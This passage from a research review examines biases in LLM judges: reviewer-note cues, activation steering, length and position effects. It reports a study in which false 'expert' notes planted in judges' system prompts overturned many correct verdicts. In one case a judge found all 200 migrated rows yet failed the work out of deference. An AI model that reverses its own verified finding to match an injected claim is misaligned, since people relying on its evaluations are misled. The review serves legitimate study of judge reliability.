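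The same figures can arise with a much smaller penalty for the note itself if the judge reacts more strongly to bad reviews than to good ones. If good reviews have no effect, the note itself lowers the score by 0.46 points and bad reviews lower it by a further 1.10. If good reviews instead add 0.29 points, the note lowers the score by 0.75 and bad reviews by a further 0.81. With two measured shifts and three unknowns, the data can't show which account is right. But this asymmetry can't explain the whole result, because praise should not lower the score, however weakly the judge responds to it. At least 0.46 points therefore need another explanation.

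The revision notes have the same problem. "Raw AI output" adds almost no information if the judge already assumes that a machine wrote the answer. If its content had no effect at all, the note's presence would lower the score by 0.57 points and the claim of careful revision would raise it by 1.34. All three markers would then be consistent with a penalty for odd text, despite the positive figure in the table.

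The researchers could get the missing measurement by adding a neutral note, such as "Previous reviewers have read this response", that leaves out the result. A drop of about 1.01 would support equal reactions to praise and criticism, while a drop of 0.46 would mean that good reviews had no effect of their own. If the neutral note did not change the score, the praise itself must have lowered it, which would suggest suspicion. A note giving a 50% approval rate would not be neutral, because a judge that expects most reviewers to approve would treat 50% as unfavorable.

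When the calculation is repeated for single benchmarks, the content of the reviewer notes has an effect of 0.84 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.86 on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.36 on GPQA. A judge that saw the questions and used the reviews as evidence should have shown a larger effect on GPQA. The common part also varied, from −0.62 on PubMedQA to −1.62 on CommonsenseQA, so a fixed penalty for odd text does not fit the results either. Higher starting scores on easy questions could partly explain both differences.

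### What the judge's internal activations add

Xu and colleagues also examined the activations of three open judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model uses to represent the text. The researchers recorded them at the last token before the score, by which point the model has read everything it will use.

In Llama-3.1-8B, plain answers formed a tight cluster, and most altered answers lay far from it, whether the cue was favourable or unfavourable. In the cases Xu and colleagues plot, this was true of bad reviews, extremist labels, claims of revision and scholarly rewrites. Neither the score nor the benchmark explained the separation.

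Good and bad cues both move the activations away from the cluster, but this does not by itself show that the model penalizes odd text, because adding a note changes a model's activations even if the note has no effect on its judgment. The displacement also pointed in a different direction for each kind of cue, more clearly in later layers, so it reflected more than the presence of something unusual.

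To test whether the displacement causes the lower scores, Xu and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Adding the direction associated with an unfavourable cue to the activations for a plain answer lowered the score as if the cue were there, and subtracting it from the activations for a marked answer moved the score back towards its value without the cue. An effect in both directions is much better evidence of causation than a correlation is.

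They ran two controls of the same strength, one with random directions and one with directions taken from other cues. The table shows how much Llama-3.1-8B's scores changed as a result, measured as the average number of points the scores would have to move to turn one set into the other.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer note | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
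| Author identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The random directions had little effect, so the scores did not fall simply because the intervention disrupted the model. Directions from other cues had an intermediate effect. The cues therefore seem to work through mechanisms that are partly shared and partly specific to each cue. A single penalty for odd text would not predict the cue-specific part.

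The sizes of the shifts do not measure the effects of the notes themselves, because the researchers chose an intervention strong enough to produce large shifts. For the three cues they tested, subtracting the direction removed only 52% to 62% of the difference between marked and plain scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also arrive at the lower score in other ways.

They also used the activations to predict which answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used for fitting, a simple linear predictor reached an AUC of 0.82. AUC here is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen answer that lost at least one point above one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4o-mini, given only the text, reached 0.62. Some of the predictor's success may come from detecting that a cue is present, which is an easier task. An activation-based detector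 distinguished altered answers from plain ones with an AUC of 0.97.

None of this shows that the response was unreasonable, because a judge that weighed reviewer notes exactly as Bayes' rule requires would pass all the same tests. It would have to represent a note's weight somewhere for the note to affect its score. Adding that representation to a plain answer would lower the score, subtracting it would restore the score, and a random change would do neither. Researchers could also use the representation to predict which scores would fall.

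A genuine error, such as "tree" for "forest" in the moss answer, might well have its own direction in the judge's activations that lowers scores. Xu and colleagues do not compare their directions with one for genuine errors. They argue that the cues do not move the judge along a general "low-quality" direction, because the main axes of variation in the activations do not separate plain answers from altered ones, but those axes may be unrelated to quality.

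Evidence that the judge handles a worthless note differently from a useful one would help. Such a difference may be hard to find inside the model, since Shapira and colleagues' intervention on a small set of weights reduced both sycophancy and useful correction.

Xu and colleagues also fitted their directions only on pairs whose scores had shifted by at least two points in the expected direction. For every cue, the mean shift was smaller than two points. For favourable reviewer notes, the rule would keep only answers whose score rose by at least two points, although the average score fell. Xu and colleagues justify this selection by arguing that there is no scoring failure to explain where a cue does not move the score. The selection is reasonable for studying large failures, but the results tell us less about how judges ordinarily respond. Cross-validation does not remove the problem, because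 the held-out cases come from the same selected group.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

Reasonable inference is most plausible as an explanation when the judge cannot check the answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* tests judges that were able to check the work they assessed. The judges received the full record of another AI agent's work, along with tools for running code, querying databases and inspecting files, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Automatic tests determined the correct verdict.

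The researchers ran each judge three times on an item and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a note in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the task. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Across all five datasets, the notes overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

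In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. When given a false note that an expert had verified that the work failed, the judge made the same checks and found all 200 rows. It then tried to reconcile its findings with the expert's claim, recounted the rows and found nothing wrong. It still failed the work, with a confidence of 0.70, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

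The two figures are confidence in opposite verdicts, so the change between them is very large. Confidence of 0.99 in success is odds of 99 to 1, and confidence of 0.70 in failure is odds of 3 to 7 for success. To justify this change, the expert's report would have to be 231 times as likely after a failed migration as after a successful one. Even an expert who caught every failure could wrongly reject no more than about one successful migration in 230.

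This is evidence against reasonable inference because the judge no longer needed the expert to find out whether the rows were there. The report could still have mattered if the expert had noticed a requirement the judge had missed. But the judge looked for a discrepancy and found none, which should have reduced the report's weight.

To see how common such cases were, the researchers had a panel of three language models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's run without the note. In 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's, the panel found that the judge had investigated about as well as before, reached the same conclusion, and then reversed its verdict to match the note. The panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 97 cases, but the annotators themselves put 73% of the sample in that same category.

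The Claude judges were also more likely to give in when they investigated for longer, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23 between the number of turns and a reversal. If they were inferring from ignorance, we would expect fewer reversals after longer investigations. The correlations are weak evidence, though, because difficult cases may need more turns and also leave more room for doubt. The two open judges reversed less often when they investigated for longer.

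Some of the reversals may have been reasonable. Without a note, the judges were right on only 70% to 76% of items, whatever confidence they stated. A judge with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of its verdict should reverse it if an expert who is right nine times in ten disagrees. All four judges also changed their wrong verdicts more often than their correct ones. Opus, for example, changed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its correct ones. The judges therefore gave some weight to the quality of their own evidence, though far too little in cases like the migration.

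An expert's verdict can also be evidence about how strictly to read a requirement. In another case, an answer used the name "huqin" for an instrument that the museum called an "erhu", a kind of huqin. The judge passed the answer without the note and failed it with the note, though the facts were the same. Deferring to the expert on whether "huqin" is close enough is easier to defend than deferring on whether 200 rows exist.

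A separate test in the study also bears on the other explanations. Sonnet marked which kinds of error appeared in failed work, while a note asserted that all of them did. The test measured the share of the remaining categories that the note led Sonnet to mark. With the same wording throughout, this share was 77% when the note was in the system prompt and 43% when it was a single turn within the record under review. Grading the note as part of the work cannot explain an effect that is larger when the note is outside the work. Suspicion of self-advertisement cannot explain the effect either, because the note was a criticism and did not come from the agent.

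A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. This counts against the explanation that judges are mainly reacting to the presence of odd text, at least in this setting. Claims from a domain expert had more effect than claims from an earlier LLM judge (80% versus 38%), and claims with "definitely" had more effect than claims with "possibly" (62% versus 22%). Deference and inference both predict these results, so the results don't distinguish between them.

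Notes reporting failure had more effect than notes reporting success on four of the five datasets. On the database tasks, for instance, notes reporting failure overturned 61% of correct pass verdicts, while notes reporting success overturned 34% of correct fail verdicts. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the figures were 21% and 36%. Some asymmetry may be reasonable, because one unmet requirement is enough to fail a task. A reviewer who reports a failure may have found that requirement, while one who reports success may have overlooked the same thing as the judge.

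### Experiments that would separate the explanations

*Grounded but Not Immune* used different judges and a different task, and put its notes where a judge has more reason to trust them. Applying the explanations to Xu and colleagues' results would take new versions of the original experiment. Three changes to the note would do much of the work:

| Explanation | Neutral note | Approval rising from 5% to 96% | Reviewers known to rate at random |
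|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted deference | No shift | Score rises | Score still follows the rating |
| Reasonable inference | Little or no shift | Score rises | Rating has no effect |
| Grading the note | Score falls | Little change | Score falls, whatever the rating |
| Suspicion | No shift | Score falls at high figures | Praise still lowers the score |
| Penalty for odd text | Score falls | Little change | Score falls, whatever the rating |
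| Stronger reaction to bad news | No shift | Low figures cost more than high figures gain | No prediction of its own |

All three tests would give the same results whether the judge grades the note as part of the response or penalizes odd text. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by moving the note outside the lines that mark the response and labeling it as material from the evaluator. The judge should then stop grading the note, but might still react to unexpected text. A neutral note that mentions reviewers might suggest that something was wrong, so the researcher should also try several other neutral notes, including an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

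Xu and colleagues have already tried five levels of the approval figure while searching for the most effective wording, but they report only the best-performing combinations. The score at each level would be more useful here.

The most direct way to distinguish deference from inference is to tell the judge how reliable the reviewers are. The prompt could state that they are right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, as Kumaran and colleagues did for a model answering questions. At 50%, a yes-or-no rating should have no effect on the judge. The researchers would also have to measure the judge's own confidence, since the right response to a rating depends on it. The same experiment could provide targets for training. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned models to update as Bayes' rule requires, and report significant reductions in both sycophancy and departures from the rule.

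Sycophancy researchers have two other ways to control for evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) uses the first, which tries to remove the evidence from the prompts. The researchers choose factual topics on which a user is unlikely to know anything new, write prompts without relevant evidence, and filter out any prompts that still contain it. Evidence is difficult to remove from a reviewer tally in this way because the tally is itself a claim to have evidence.

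*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) varies the evidence instead. In one condition, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model receives a reference note with real evidence, and in a third, the user states the same evidence as an opinion. A version for judges could compare a bare tally of bad reviews, a specific criticism that the judge can check, such as "the second step divides by the wrong number", and the same criticism attributed to the reviewers. If the tally lowers the judge's score as much as a correct criticism does, even on answers the judge can verify, the judge is responding to disapproval more than to reasons.

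People should take the same test in the same format. Separate groups would rate the plain and marked answers, so that no rater saw both versions of an answer. The raters would need the judge's prompt and the same statement about the reviewers' reliability, and the researchers would need to record how well each rater could solve the question. A drop in the human ratings would not prove that it was warranted, because people can also defer too much. The researchers would therefore need to compare the drop with the stated reliability for both people and model judges.

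Telling the judge to ignore the note would show how much of the effect depends on the judge's assumption that it may use the note. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested a similar instruction, warning Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling it not to defer to it. The note then overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. The instruction therefore did not make the judge better at telling good notes from bad ones. If Xu and colleagues' experiment included an explicit rule to disregard the note, any remaining shift in the score would be an error, even if the note were good evidence. If neutral and favourable notes still lowered the score under that rule, deference to the reviewers could not explain the drop.

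## Length: more information or mere words

Length is the hardest cue to interpret, because a longer answer often contains more of what the judge is supposed to assess. If one answer to a medical question has 300 words and another has 60, the longer one may include a warning that the patient needs, or it may just repeat itself. A judge that prefers the longer answer may be responding to the warning, to the chance that a longer answer contains one, or to length alone, and its verdict is the same in each case.

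### Longer answers that may have been better

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 prefers longer answers. They had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw unless GPT-4 chose the same answer both times. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when it was much longer. But the researchers admit that this does not establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been more helpful.

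They therefore used a collection of conversations that people had already compared. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The two rates of agreement differed by 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

A judge can have a gap like this without giving length too much weight. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge can tell which answer is better in only half of all pairs. If it picks the longer answer whenever it can't tell, it agrees with people on every pair where they chose the longer answer and on half of the others, a gap of 0.5. Its overall agreement is 80%. If it tossed a coin instead, the gap would vanish, but agreement would fall to 75%. People did favour longer answers in the data Saito and colleagues used, so GPT-4 could have had a sizeable gap even if it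 was using length sensibly.

### Splitting length into information and desirability

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked what judges reward when they reward length. They assumed that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, or how acceptable the answer is regardless of its length. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. $H$ is information mass, which the researchers measured as conditional entropy. This is roughly the amount of varied content that the instruction does not already determine. Pasting an answer three times triples its length but adds no information mass.

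In the main experiment, a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 805 instructions under different prompts. The same model then compared these answers with its ordinary ones, so a win rate of 50% is neutral. To test desirability, Hu and colleagues kept information mass about equal. Answers pasted three times won less than half the time, as did answers written to be biased, illogical, toxic or full of loosely related detail. Prompts that asked for relevance or sound logic raised the win rate above half. To test information mass, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers with no other condition on quality. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 65.8%.

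These results rule out the simplest explanation, that GPT-4 just preferred more words, because a tripled answer lost to the original despite being far longer.

The formula explains less than it seems to, because hardly any result would count against it. One can attribute a longer answer's win to its information and its loss to low desirability. Entropy also doesn't measure truth, so an invented detail can add as much entropy as a real one. Still, the distinction is useful because it directs attention to whether the extra words add anything, and whether the judge detects when they don't.

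### Natural differences and rewritten answers

Saito and colleagues compared answers that a model happened to write at different lengths. Such pairs are realistic, but the answers differ in much more than length. The alternative is to lengthen a single answer, as experimenters did in an earlier test that Saito and colleagues describe, where they padded lists by repeating items. The padded lists fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10%.

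Repeating list items clearly adds nothing, but most padding is harder to judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, annotators agreed at least 97% of the time about the effect of changes in format, register and clause order, but only 69% of the time about padding and 40% about elaboration, such as a phrase that names something more precisely.

Padding can also make an answer worse by making its main point harder to find. A judge that prefers the unpadded version may be reacting to the padded version's clumsier prose rather than its length.

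| Comparison | What differs besides length | What a preference for the longer answer could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two naturally written answers | Facts, accuracy, effort, style | The longer answer is better, or the judge favours length |
| An answer and a padded version | Filler, clarity, sometimes the claims | The judge favours length, or the elaboration helps |
| An answer and a truncated version | Missing content, an abrupt ending | The judge noticed the missing content, or it favours length |

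### Padding against truncation

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the same five judges on padding and truncation. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short and an expanded answer to each of 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction-following. The expanded answers were supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. For the truncation test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length.

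The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter in 30%, or that it chose them in 50% and 10%, with ties in the rest. Truncation accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, reasoning and rubric | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
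|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

A judge that responded only to length would favour padded answers and always choose the complete answer over the truncated one. A judge that responded only to content would also choose the complete answer, but would have no preference about padding or a slight one against it. A judge that responded to neither would have no preference about padding and would choose the complete answer about half the time.

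The truncation results therefore rule out indifference, but only the padding results can distinguish a judge that assesses content from one that counts words. Under the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models seem to be influenced at least partly by length, while GPT-4o and Claude seem to respond more to content. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer in the padding test, but its perfect truncation score shows that it does not prefer shorter answers in general. Llama does not respond to length alone, because a judge that only counted words would have got all 25 truncated pairs right, and Llama got 22.

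Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance unless it judged nearly all the other pairs to be ties. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score became slightly positive and GPT-4o's rose to +0.26. Adding a rubric raised both scores a little more. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, so a judge following it had some reason to favour a fuller answer. Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench was also highest (69.5%, up from 58.0% with the plain prompt) under the prompt that produced its highest padding score.

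The high scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be chance, but they may reflect more than a preference for padding. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer. A judge would score +0.32 without favouring padding if it preferred the original in all 16, perhaps because the rewrite had lost something, and split evenly on the other 34. The original answers were also short, and a reader of a 64-word answer to a coding question might welcome some elaboration even if it adds no new facts.

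Length has almost no effect in other tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* cites an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments in which every judge's verbosity bias was below 0.011. A figure like +0.44 therefore describes one judge on one set of pairs, and may be a poor guide to how the same judge treats length elsewhere.

### Equal length in news summaries

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) first compares summaries at their natural lengths, then removes most of the differences in length. Four open models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Winners were 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

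The researchers then required each summary to come within 10% of a target, set at a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent the model the difference from the target, and the model rewrote the summary until it complied. After this, the longer summary won only about 57% of comparisons (54.7% to 59.1% across the judges), and the average difference between winner and loser shrank to about one word. The longer summary's advantage over the 50% that would show no preference fell by about 70%.

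The drop suggests that something tied to length had influenced the verdicts. It does not show that the judges had favored empty words, because the rewriting also changed the content. Most first drafts were too short, so rewriting them to the target length usually meant adding text rather than trimming padding. The median first draft was 23% of the target length for GLM-4.5-Air, 77% for Kimi-K2, and just over 90% for the other two models.

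With a target of 80 words, GLM's typical draft would have had about 18. A summary that short leaves out most of the article, and a judge is right to prefer a fuller one. When a draft was too short, the program prompted the model to add "more important details". Length control therefore often added information to short summaries, so a judge responding only to information would also have shown a drop.

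Nor did the judges' instructions make the extra information irrelevant. They asked which summary the judge preferred and did not mention a length limit.

The remaining 57% is just as hard to interpret. Two summaries within the permitted range can still differ by up to a fifth of the target length, and a model that writes good summaries may also use more of the permitted length. Zarei and colleagues warn that equal length does not guarantee equal information and that repeated rewriting can alter the content. They found almost no relation between the number of rewrites and the judges' preferences (an average correlation of 0.03), which is some evidence that rewriting did not harm the summaries. But they collected no human ratings, so nobody knows how often a reader would have preferred the longer summary, before or after the change. Once the lengths were nearly equal, the order of the summaries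 strongly influenced the verdicts.

A cleaner experiment would vary length and content separately. It would present the same facts in 60 words and in 80, and then different numbers of facts in 80 words.

### Apparent information at equal length

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, came closer to this separation, using judges that assess answers to questions about images. One question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the image does not show the name, while the other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name could not be determined.

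The researchers compared how often a judge agreed with people when they preferred the more informative answer and when they preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o agreed 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59.0 points. Its gap between longer and shorter answers was 32.9 points. When Zou and colleagues made a version of the benchmark in which the paired answers were nearly equal in length, GPT-4o's informativeness gap fell to 44.6 points. The gaps for three other judges, which had ranged from 40.6 to 60.2 points, fell to between 33.7 and 40.2. Most of the preference for informative-looking answers therefore did not depend on length.

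Like the gap that Saito and colleagues measured, this does not prove that the judges were unreasonable. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4o did (66.5%). Standard judging prompts also list helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail alongside accuracy, so a judge that follows them has reason to prefer informative answers. GPT-4o itself labelled which answer in each pair was more informative, so the labels may partly reflect its own preferences.

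As a remedy, the researchers had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into a reference text, and compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose to 75.8%. The model could therefore detect many of the false details but had given them too little weight. This is stronger evidence of bias than any of the length results alone.

### What people prefer

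People also tend to choose longer answers. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages and had native speakers and GPT-4 make 21,690 comparisons between them, with three people voting on each. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, people slightly more so. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time.

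When two answers differed by more than 100 words, the preference for the longer one weakened in both people and GPT-4. Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, since many of the models were weak in these languages. If so, people and GPT-4 were right to favour length less in these cases, because it was no longer a good sign of quality.

In Hu and colleagues' study, people chose the concise answers less often than the GPT-4 judge did, in 10.8% of comparisons compared with 16.0%. They also chose the detailed answers less often, in 61.6% compared with 65.8%.

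This can be reconciled with the rewriting experiment described earlier, in which people chose the longer version in only about a third of the pairs while reward models chose it in 60%. Those pairs held the content roughly constant, whereas a naturally longer answer usually says more. People preferred longer answers only when the extra length was likely to add content, as readers who care about content would. The studies used different people, languages and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, as with bullet points and other structure, a judge that prefers length even in padded answers is probably applying a useful rule of thumb where it no longer holds.

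### Overcorrection

Attempts to remove length bias can create the opposite bias. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, consists of pairs of answers, one of which is labelled as better. To stop models from scoring well by choosing the longer answer, its makers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* checked 2,985 released pairs and found that the better answer was longer in 40.3% of them, so the rule evidently did not hold for every pair. But always choosing the shorter answer was correct 59.7% of the time.

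On RewardBench, the odds are about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the shorter answer, so a judge that had learned to prefer brevity would score above chance without understanding either answer. A judge that preferred longer answers would lose marks, even if longer answers were usually better in the work it was meant for. In the natural comparisons by Watts and colleagues, people tended to prefer the longer answer. Because the value of length as evidence varies between settings, a judge cannot learn the right weight for it from a single benchmark.

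RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, handles the problem better by presenting every pair at three levels of style. A predictor that used only surface features, like the one tested on MT-Bench, matched 54.7% of RM-Bench's labels and 62.4% of RewardBench's.

Another common correction, the length-controlled win rate, uses a regression to remove the part of a model's win rate that correlates with length. Hu and colleagues compared it with human votes. They also collected votes on pairs matched for length, in which the model's answer was compared with a GPT-4 answer from the same word-count band. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won.

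| Prompt for the answers | GPT-4's votes | Human votes | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues object that the length-controlled figures differ from ordinary human votes by as much as 24 points, in the case of concise answers. This comparison is unfair because the correction is supposed to estimate what would happen if the lengths were equal. Human votes on pairs matched for length are a better standard, and the correction differs from them by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. All three errors favour shorter answers, though. People still preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers when length was matched, while the correction put them just below half. The matched pairs are an imperfect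 standard too, because asking GPT-4 to write to a given length may change the quality of its answers.

A developer who dismisses every gain that comes with longer answers can discard real improvement. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2 before and after preference training. Training lengthened the largest model's answers from 184 to 267 words on average and raised its win rate by 8.3 points. The gain was still 7.0 points when its answers were compared with reference answers of similar length. The same comparison reduced the smallest model's gain from 4.7 points to 3.2.

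Zou and colleagues also found that a judge with less length bias can be a worse judge. In one of their tests, GPT-4o answered each question and then used its own answer as the reference. Its length gap fell from 32.9 points to 16.9, but its agreement with people also fell, from 66.5% to 65.1%, partly because it rejected correct details that its answer had left out. Correcting the two candidate answers and using the result as the reference left a larger length gap, 20.3 points, but raised agreement with people to 75.8%.

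## Position: order effects, ties and forced choices

Position is simpler to interpret than length, whose value as evidence of quality varies from one set of answers to the next. If a coin toss decides which answer comes first, the better answer is as likely to be first as second. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and position should not affect the verdict.

### What a reversed verdict proves

Suppose one of two answers is better and the judge must choose between them. If it picks the same slot in both orders of a swap test, its two verdicts contradict each other, so exactly one is wrong. We can show this without knowing which one, whereas showing that a shift due to markers or length was an error took human ratings or an estimate of how strong the cue was as evidence.

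The test also gives a minimum error rate. A judge that reverses its verdict on 40% of such pairs is wrong in at least 20% of its comparisons, since one of the two verdicts in each reversal is wrong. The true rate may be higher, because a judge can also prefer the worse answer in both orders.

The argument fails when the answers are equally good. A forced choice between them has to be arbitrary, and "take the first" is as good a rule as any. The verdict carries no information, but it isn't an error about quality either. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, this rule is better than tossing a coin, because it gives each answer exactly one win, while a coin gives both wins to the same answer half the time. The rule biases the comparison when one model's answers always come first, because that model then wins every tie.

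Gu and colleagues describe two measures for the swap test. Position consistency is how often the judge picks the same answer after the swap, and preference fairness is how far it favours one slot over the other. A judge can do badly on consistency and well on fairness if its verdicts are erratic but favour neither slot.

### Discernment and lean

A simple model separates a judge's ability to see quality from its preference for a slot:

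$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b \cdot d + g)}}.$$

Here $d$ is how much better the first answer is than the second (negative if it is worse), $b$ is the judge's discernment, and $g$ is its lean towards the first slot. Order terms like $g$ are much older than language models. *DIAL* (2026) cites work by Davidson and Beaver from 1977.

Suppose $b \cdot d = 1$ when the better answer comes first, and the judge has $g = 0.5$. The judge picks the better answer 82% of the time when it comes first. When it comes second, $b \cdot d$ is −1 and the judge picks the first answer 38% of the time, so it picks the better answer 62% of the time. Without the lean, it would pick the better answer 73% of the time in either position.

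If the two verdicts are independent, this judge picks the same slot twice on 42% of such pairs (the first slot on 31%, the second on 11%). A judge with the same discernment and no lean would do so on 39%, split evenly between the slots. The reversal rate is therefore a poor measure of lean, which appears instead in the split between the slots.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that the two orders together identify both quantities. In the example, the log odds of choosing the first slot are 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other. Their average is the lean, 0.5, and half their difference is $b \cdot d$, which is 1. With only the first order, an analyst sees the sum, 1.5, and cannot separate its two parts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the more general point that correcting a judge from its comparisons alone depends on an assumption about how to separate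 bias from quality, unless the design makes that separation measurable.

Psychologists draw the same distinction in signal detection theory, which they developed to study perception. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is the threshold for giving one response instead of the other. Cacioli (2026) explains in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that changing the rewards for each response should move the criterion but not the sensitivity, while degrading the stimulus should do the opposite. A judge's discernment corresponds to sensitivity, and its lean corresponds to the criterion.

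*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) tested whether the order of options affects the criterion. Six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, with the two answer words in either order. Changing the order moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and sensitivity by only 0.16, in no consistent direction. If a model could not distinguish the texts and answered "AI" half the time, a criterion shift of 0.78 would reduce that to 22%. Some effects were far larger. One base model, OLMo 2, called 89% of short chat messages AI-written under one order and none under the other. The finding fits the model described above, but these models were choosing between two words to describe a single text, so it does not show that the order of two rival answers works the same way.

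### What averaging leaves behind

The usual remedy is to show the judge both orders and average the verdicts. This stops either answer from gaining an advantage, but the average still understates how well the judge can tell the answers apart. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. For a pair with $b \cdot d = 1$, the better answer wins 96% of the time when it is first and 23% when it is second. The average is 60%, compared with 73% without the judge's lean toward the first answer.

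Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the size of this effect. When answers are close in quality, a judge's apparent discernment shrinks to about $1 - D^2$ of its true value, where $D$ is the share of times the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the share of times it picks the second. In the example, $D$ is 0.8 and only 36% of the discernment remains visible. They checked the formula on 15 real judges, using separate questions to estimate the lean and the discernment, and the predicted and observed reductions had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Llama-4-Scout's estimated discernment rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the statistical model included position. On MT-Bench, the correction moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, in agreement with human votes, but changed no other ranks among the six models.

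A developer who drops judges for low discernment may therefore drop some whose only problem is a strong lean. But not every judge with a strong lean has good discernment. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its estimated discernment was still zero after the correction. When a judge nearly always gives the same response, there is little evidence of what else it can do.

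### Dependence on the quality gap

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations, using answers from about 40 models to 22 kinds of task. They also measured repetition stability, whether a judge gives the same verdict when nothing changes. This matters because an erratic judge will fail a swap test even if order has no effect on it. They concluded that the order effects were not due to chance and varied considerably between judges and tasks. The effects depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the material.

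A constant lean toward one position would change verdicts mostly when the answers are close in quality, so this pattern doesn't show that judges use position only when they can't decide on quality. With the lean fixed at $g = 0.5$, moving an answer from second place to first raises its chance of winning by 24 percentage points if the answers are equal, by 20 points if $b \cdot d = 1$, and by only 2 points if $b \cdot d = 4$.

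### The slot next to the article

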